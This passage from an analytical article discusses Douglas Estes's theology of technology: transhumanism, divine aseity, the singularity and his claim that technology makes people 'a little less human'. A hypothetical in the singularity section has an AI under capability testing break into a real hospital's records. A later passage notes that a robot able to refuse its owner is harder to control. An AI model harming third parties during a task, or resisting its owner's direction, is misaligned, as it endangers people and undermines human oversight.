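The reviewer for Canadian Mennonite compares Estes with a more cautious writer, Daryl Culp, a theologian who teaches at Humber College in Toronto and privately published *Deus in Machina* in 2018. Both think that whether technology is good or bad depends on the case. Estes wishes he could "peer ahead and see the good that humanity will have achieved" by the next century, while Culp focuses on potential harm and raises more ethical concerns about genetic experiments and AI. The reviewer finds Culp more spiritually aware and thinks he asks deeper questions.

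Culp argues that technology cuts people off from their surroundings by putting them "in a position of mastery". For example, a family with central heating no longer has to know where its fuel comes from or gather around one fire in the evening. This loss occurs even though nobody has misused the boiler, so people will not discover it by asking whether a tool is used for good or evil.

Estes could reply that separation from the environment is sometimes the purpose of a technology, as when pipes and sewers kept Boston's infants away from contaminated water. Culp's worry is more convincing about human relationships, which he urges readers to protect, because a care robot can work perfectly and still leave an old man with fewer visitors. Estes comes close to Culp's view near the end of his book, where he writes that using technology more makes people less human.

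## What does the book say about God, artificial intelligence and becoming less human?

Estes ends an argument about God by remarking that technology makes people less human. He describes transhumanists as wanting people to need nothing outside themselves. He argues that this hope is false because only God is like that, and that people who pursue it end up trusting things they have made. He adds that God stays the same whatever people build.

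### Self-sufficiency and the other attributes of God

Estes writes that transhumanist ideas bring with them "a spirit of aseity" and suggest that "we are all that matters in our universe" (page 47, quoted by Sherwood). Aseity, from the Latin *a se* ("from himself"), means existing without a source or outside support, as Christians believe God does.

No technology could provide the independence Estes thinks transhumanists want. A woman who replaced each organ as it failed and lived for a thousand years would still need spare parts, electricity and the people who supply them, so she would depend on more things than her grandmother did. Estes is right that the promise is false, but it is less clear how many people believe it. Most people who take Tylenol want to get rid of a headache and have no view on whether they need God. Estes may mean that a habit builds slowly, and that a man who can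 solve most of his troubles at the pharmacy prays less often. That is plausible, but settling it would take evidence about religious practice.

The criticism also depends on Estes's strong definition of transhumanism. A guest in the Beatrice Institute's *Can Christians Embrace Transhumanism on Their Own Terms?* argues that people have a mandate to take part in new creations because God made them in his image, and that Christians should embrace transhumanism and help steer it. Someone who wants a brain implant to serve God better is a transhumanist only in the weaker sense. Estes also welcomes technology that heals, so he and the guest disagree partly over what "transhumanism" means.

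Herzfeld describes the work of David Noble, who traced the wish to transcend human limits through technology back to Christian thinkers. He followed it from the medieval philosopher Erigena through the monks, Columbus, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton to today's astronauts and transhumanists. If Noble is right, the church helped to spread the attitude that Estes blames on "culture".

Lewis picks out three more divine attributes that computers seem to be acquiring: omniscience (knowing everything), omnipresence (being present everywhere) and omnipotence (being able to do anything, though theologians usually exclude contradictions, such as drawing a square circle). A company that records searches, purchases and movements can seem to know everything about a customer, and phones and cameras extend its reach to almost everywhere she goes.

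But Christians describe God as different in kind from any technology. A network covers a city with a camera on every corner, whereas God, on the traditional view, is wholly present at each one. A database holds a woman's secret only if she has left some trace of it. And a power that doubles every year is still finite every year, so it never gets closer to being infinite. Lewis reports that Estes likewise concludes that future technologies may make people more godlike but will never match God's power.

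This argument answers a believer's fear that computers will make God obsolete. It is less useful to someone harmed by the company's records, because the company doesn't need to know everything to harm her.

### Why people build gods

Estes predicts that some future technologies will be "superior to humanity". He says this will happen because people "cannot accept the God who already is superior to us", a line Lewis quotes. He adds that people will build the new gods on a "half-truth" about who they are. Lewis does not explain the half-truth. It may mean that people are makers, as their own maker intended, but forget that they were made.

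This is hard to accept as a description of why engineers build AI. Many want money, an interesting problem or a cure for a disease, and some are Christians. Estes probably means something more general, in line with the old teaching that pride lies behind other sins. Kotzé (2020), in *A Christian Doctrine of Sin and Transhumanism in the Public Sphere*, also starts from pride and observes that even secular writers often describe transhumanism as "playing God". On this view, pride can shape a person's work without her knowing it, so interviews with engineers could neither refute nor confirm Estes's claim.

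Estes does not always treat the wish to be like God as a fault. In his 2017 essay for Christianity Today, he traced both this wish and the urge to create to the image of God in people. This is consistent with his criticism of the wish elsewhere if he distinguishes resembling God from replacing him, though an observer may find it hard to tell which an engineer is doing. Canadian Mennonite's reviewer thinks Estes sees the danger as mostly a potential one, that people in the future might put their faith in technology instead of God.

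### If nothing can threaten God, are people safe?

When Christianity Today asked for the book's main point, Estes called God a rock that people can hold on to while their culture changes. Theologians call God's unchanging nature immutability. Aseity, the doctrine that God needs nothing, helps explain why no technology could threaten him, since a person or machine can harm someone only by damaging something he needs. This reasoning is sound for anyone who accepts the doctrine.

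Chris, a friend of Estes who reviewed the book on Goodreads, noticed that Estes's optimism seems to rest on the idea that created things can't threaten God. But most people who worry about technology are worried about themselves and their children, and this idea doesn't show that they are safe. On Estes's view, God was just as unchanging in the 1870s, when about a fifth of Boston's infants died before their first birthday.

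The argument also depends on the premise that God loves people and will redeem them. Estes surely believes this, and two of the endorsers on Herald Press's page state it. Quentin Kinnison of Fresno Pacific University says that God is present, loves people and remains committed to their redemption, and Taylor says that God will be with people even if the technological future is terrifying. They promise God's company and eventual rescue, though terrible things may happen first. This promise can keep a person from panicking, but it doesn't justify skipping safety precautions such as bridge inspections.

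Estes adds that people must not think technology changes their relationship with God. Technology cannot change God's side of the relationship, but it can change a person's side, since a man who spends every evening in virtual reality may well stop praying. Estes's own argument depends on this being possible, because otherwise the messages people get from culture about Tylenol would not matter.

His call for more exact Bible study comes from the same contrast between a constant God and a changing world. In the interview he quotes Ecclesiastes, that there is nothing new under the sun, but also says there has been nothing like biohacking before. If nothing were new, the casual reading that served earlier generations would still be enough. Perhaps he means that the temptations are old but take unfamiliar forms. Anyone can recognise a golden calf as an idol, but to judge whether a family has made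 an idol of its AI adviser, a reader has to know whether the calf was wrong because people made it, bowed to it or trusted it to lead them.

On page 132 Estes says the whole church must work harder at this to have anything to say to a future world. Sherwood considers this call one of the book's vital contributions. It is natural advice from a scholar of New Testament Greek, but exact study does not guarantee agreement. Mennonites and most Baptists have read the same sentences about loving one's enemies for centuries, yet they would still disagree about whether a Christian may fly a military drone.

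### Artificial intelligence and the singularity

Estes cautiously calls the singularity "a possible event in the near future" (page 101). Kurzweil is bolder, predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. In 2016, Christianity Today reported wide disagreement among scientists. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis said that the brain was too complex to reverse-engineer, and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker expected economic, biological and social obstacles to prevent a singularity. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, thought it conceivable in the very distant future, while the physicist Stephen Hawking thought it could come within a few decades. The magazine's writer added that, if it did come, people would in essence have created an all-knowing and all-powerful digital god. Estes's doctrine of aseity, that God depends on nothing else to exist, is a reply to this, because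 even such a machine would need a power supply.

The Gospel Coalition's reviewer thinks the subject takes up too much of the book and overshadows the harm that AI already does, such as in drone warfare and through racial bias in automated decisions on home loans. Such bias can be unintentional. If a bank trains its software on past loans, and past lenders avoided black neighbourhoods, the software may learn to mark down applicants from those neighbourhoods even without data on their race. The reviewer grants that Estes discusses some current controversies, but says that readers may come away thinking the revolutionary technology is still to come, although they already have it.

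This is a good objection, and it applies to the theology as well as to the choice of examples. Estes answers the false promise of each technology with an attribute of God, but the woman the bank refuses a loan never thought the software was divine. The reviewer recommends the doctrine of the image of God, which is more useful here. If God made her in his image, the bank owes her a fair hearing, which requires it to be able to explain its refusal.

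However, Estes's interest in the future looks better justified now than when the review was written. ChatGPT appeared four years after the book and reached hundreds of millions of people within another three, so a church that had discussed only the AI of 2018 would have been unprepared for it. This does not show that a singularity is coming, but even the later of Kurzweil's two dates falls within the working lives of the young Christians to whom Sherwood recommends the book. They have reason to ask now what they would do if Kurzweil is right.

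Present harm and future danger can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a company tests whether its AI can break into computer systems. The engineers set up simulated targets, but one engineer connects the test to the internet by mistake, and the AI breaks into a real hospital's records. The harm would be immediate, but many readers would expect its cause, a machine acting without a person directing each step, only in the distant future.

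Estes's example of a homeowner who reprograms a robot to steal does not cover this case, because nobody decided that the AI should attack a real hospital. Someone who holds the instrumental view can still blame the people who trained the AI and set up the test. The practical question is then how to train and test such systems properly. No reviewer says that the book discusses how engineers could make AI safe or how governments should regulate it, and Estes doesn't say so in his interview either. His closest comments are his general advice to consider consequences and his remark that voters could restrict facial recognition.

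### "A little less human"

The most disputed passage in the book is on page 195, in the last chapter. Estes writes that the more people use technology and commit to it, "the more it makes us a little less human". He says that by the singularity they will have handed their bodies over to a synthetic biology that "literally changes who we are, from the outside in". They will look different, and they will take in information and think differently. If this goes far enough, he says, "we will barely be human".

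The Gospel Coalition's reviewer calls the claim false and the argument dangerous. In the reviewer's view, people are human because God created them in his likeness, and no machine can undo what God has done or what he says about them. The reviewer allows that Estes may be trying to shock his readers' consciences, but worries that such language leads people to see themselves as advanced machines.

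Who is right depends on what the image of God is. Marius Dorobantu outlines several theological answers in his abstract for *Generating Wisdom*, Museum of the Bible's conference on AI and the Bible. An older approach holds that the image is something people possess, such as reason. Later approaches find it in the task God gives people, in their relationship with him, or in what they will one day become. If the image is a capacity, a technology that damages that capacity might damage the image, but a brain implant cannot damage an image that rests on God's relationship with people.

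The reviewer's reply needs an answer of the latter kind, but the review ends by saying that to be truly human is to exhibit the characteristics God gave people and to use their rational minds well. The reply is stronger without that definition, which implies that a person could become less human by losing those characteristics. The definition also implies that Marjorie, who has Alzheimer's disease, is less human than her daughter, which the reviewer would presumably reject.

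Estes's wording is also hard to defend. A change in how people look or think is a change in their features, but he wrote that technology changes who they are. He could have made the weaker claim that it makes people live less humanly, as a prison or a production line might. A year earlier, he had written in his Christianity Today essay that "the divine design itself" is what makes people human, which is close to the reviewer's position.

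The passage doesn't fit the instrumental view as it stands, because the loss of humanity on page 195 depends on how much people use technology, not on what they use it for. A diabetic with an insulin pump would therefore seem a little less human than someone without one. The phrase "It makes us" also attributes to technology a kind of power over people that Estes denies on pages 39 and 40.

One way to reconcile the two is to stress the word "commit", though this is an interpretation that Estes is not known to have offered. On this reading, people choose to rely on technology as they should rely on God. Since depending on God is part of being a creature, they live less and less as the creatures they are. This reading fits his argument about aseity and keeps people responsible for the result. It also exempts the diabetic, who can use her pump without treating it as a saviour. However, it does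 not explain why Estes also wrote "use", and it comes close to the moderate determinists' view that many free choices can add up to a change nobody chose.

Canadian Mennonite's reviewer quotes the sentence without the words "a little", which makes it harsher, but adds that Estes sees no imminent danger and looks forward to technological progress. Estes can hold these views together if the serious loss is far off. But if every further use counts, the process must already have begun.

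### Robots, cyborgs and the Bible in his other work

In the 2017 essay, Estes argued that people make robots in their own image. He expected AI to magnify human immorality, and he thought ethical rules would be necessary but not enough. He proposed that makers follow God's example and try to build machines that can relate and love as well as obey. He argued that people in films such as *Chappie* exploit robots because they have made robots that can be exploited. He also pointed to Jesus as a creator who served those he had made.

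The idea is generous, but it fits poorly with the book's view of technology, because a machine that can love is no longer just a tool. It also makes control harder. Estes connects love with the ability to refuse it, and a robot that can refuse its owner might do so when the owner most needs it to stop. He said he was not arguing for AI without limits, but he did not say what the limits should be.

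Estes continues the book's critique of transhumanism in his 2019 article "Sin and the Cyborg", whose subtitle raises the question of whether a posthuman, a being that technology has carried beyond the human, could still sin. Billington (2019), in *Bulletin of Ecclesial Theology 6, 1 (2019)*, reproduces Matthew Mason's summary from the issue's editorial. According to Mason, Estes criticises the transhumanists' optimism because technology is powerless against sin. A person with a better memory, for example, can still lie. This criticism is consistent with Estes calling himself a tech optimist, because he expects technology to heal bodies but not to make people morally better.

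Estes's later view of becoming less human is nearly the reverse of the one on page 195. In "Postdigital Humans" (2022), an essay that New College of Florida lists among his publications, he argues that human beings are already cyborgs and that life on earth is innately technological. He says that progress amplifies people's humanness because they can do more. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking in 2018 only of technology that replaces the body, though he wrote about the use of technology in general.

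His tone about the distant future has become more hopeful too. At the Museum of the Bible conference, held in July 2024 according to the museum's recap, he spoke on AI and apocalypse, the kind of ancient writing that includes the Book of Revelation. His abstract rejects the common idea that AI is a sign of the disasters in Revelation and ends by suggesting that it may help to fulfil apocalypse "in a good way". The last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence for Bible Translation and Interpretation* (2026), which Estes edited, has a slightly altered version of the talk's title.

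The other book he edited in 2026, *40 Bible Passages about AI*, is close to the programme he set out on page 132. He prepared it with Marcus Schwarting, an AI researcher who applies machine learning to chemistry, and Friendship Press scheduled it for August. More than twenty scholars contributed. The passages come from across the Bible instead of relying on familiar texts, and each has a short essay on why it matters now. The contributors express their own views. Stark, for example, drew his contrast between tool and oracle from 1 Corinthians 8, and wrote another essay on John 1 about how language, including AI's, can form a world.

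Estes and Schwarting discussed the new collection on a podcast, AI and Faith's *How to Use the Bible to Guide Our Artificial Intelligence Decisions*. That title implies more direct help than Estes offered on page 132, where he stressed how hard it had become to get from the biblical text to a decision. The collection starts with a passage of Scripture, whereas each chapter of *Braving the Future* starts with a film and a machine, so readers of the collection can see how many steps it takes to apply an ancient text to a chatbot.
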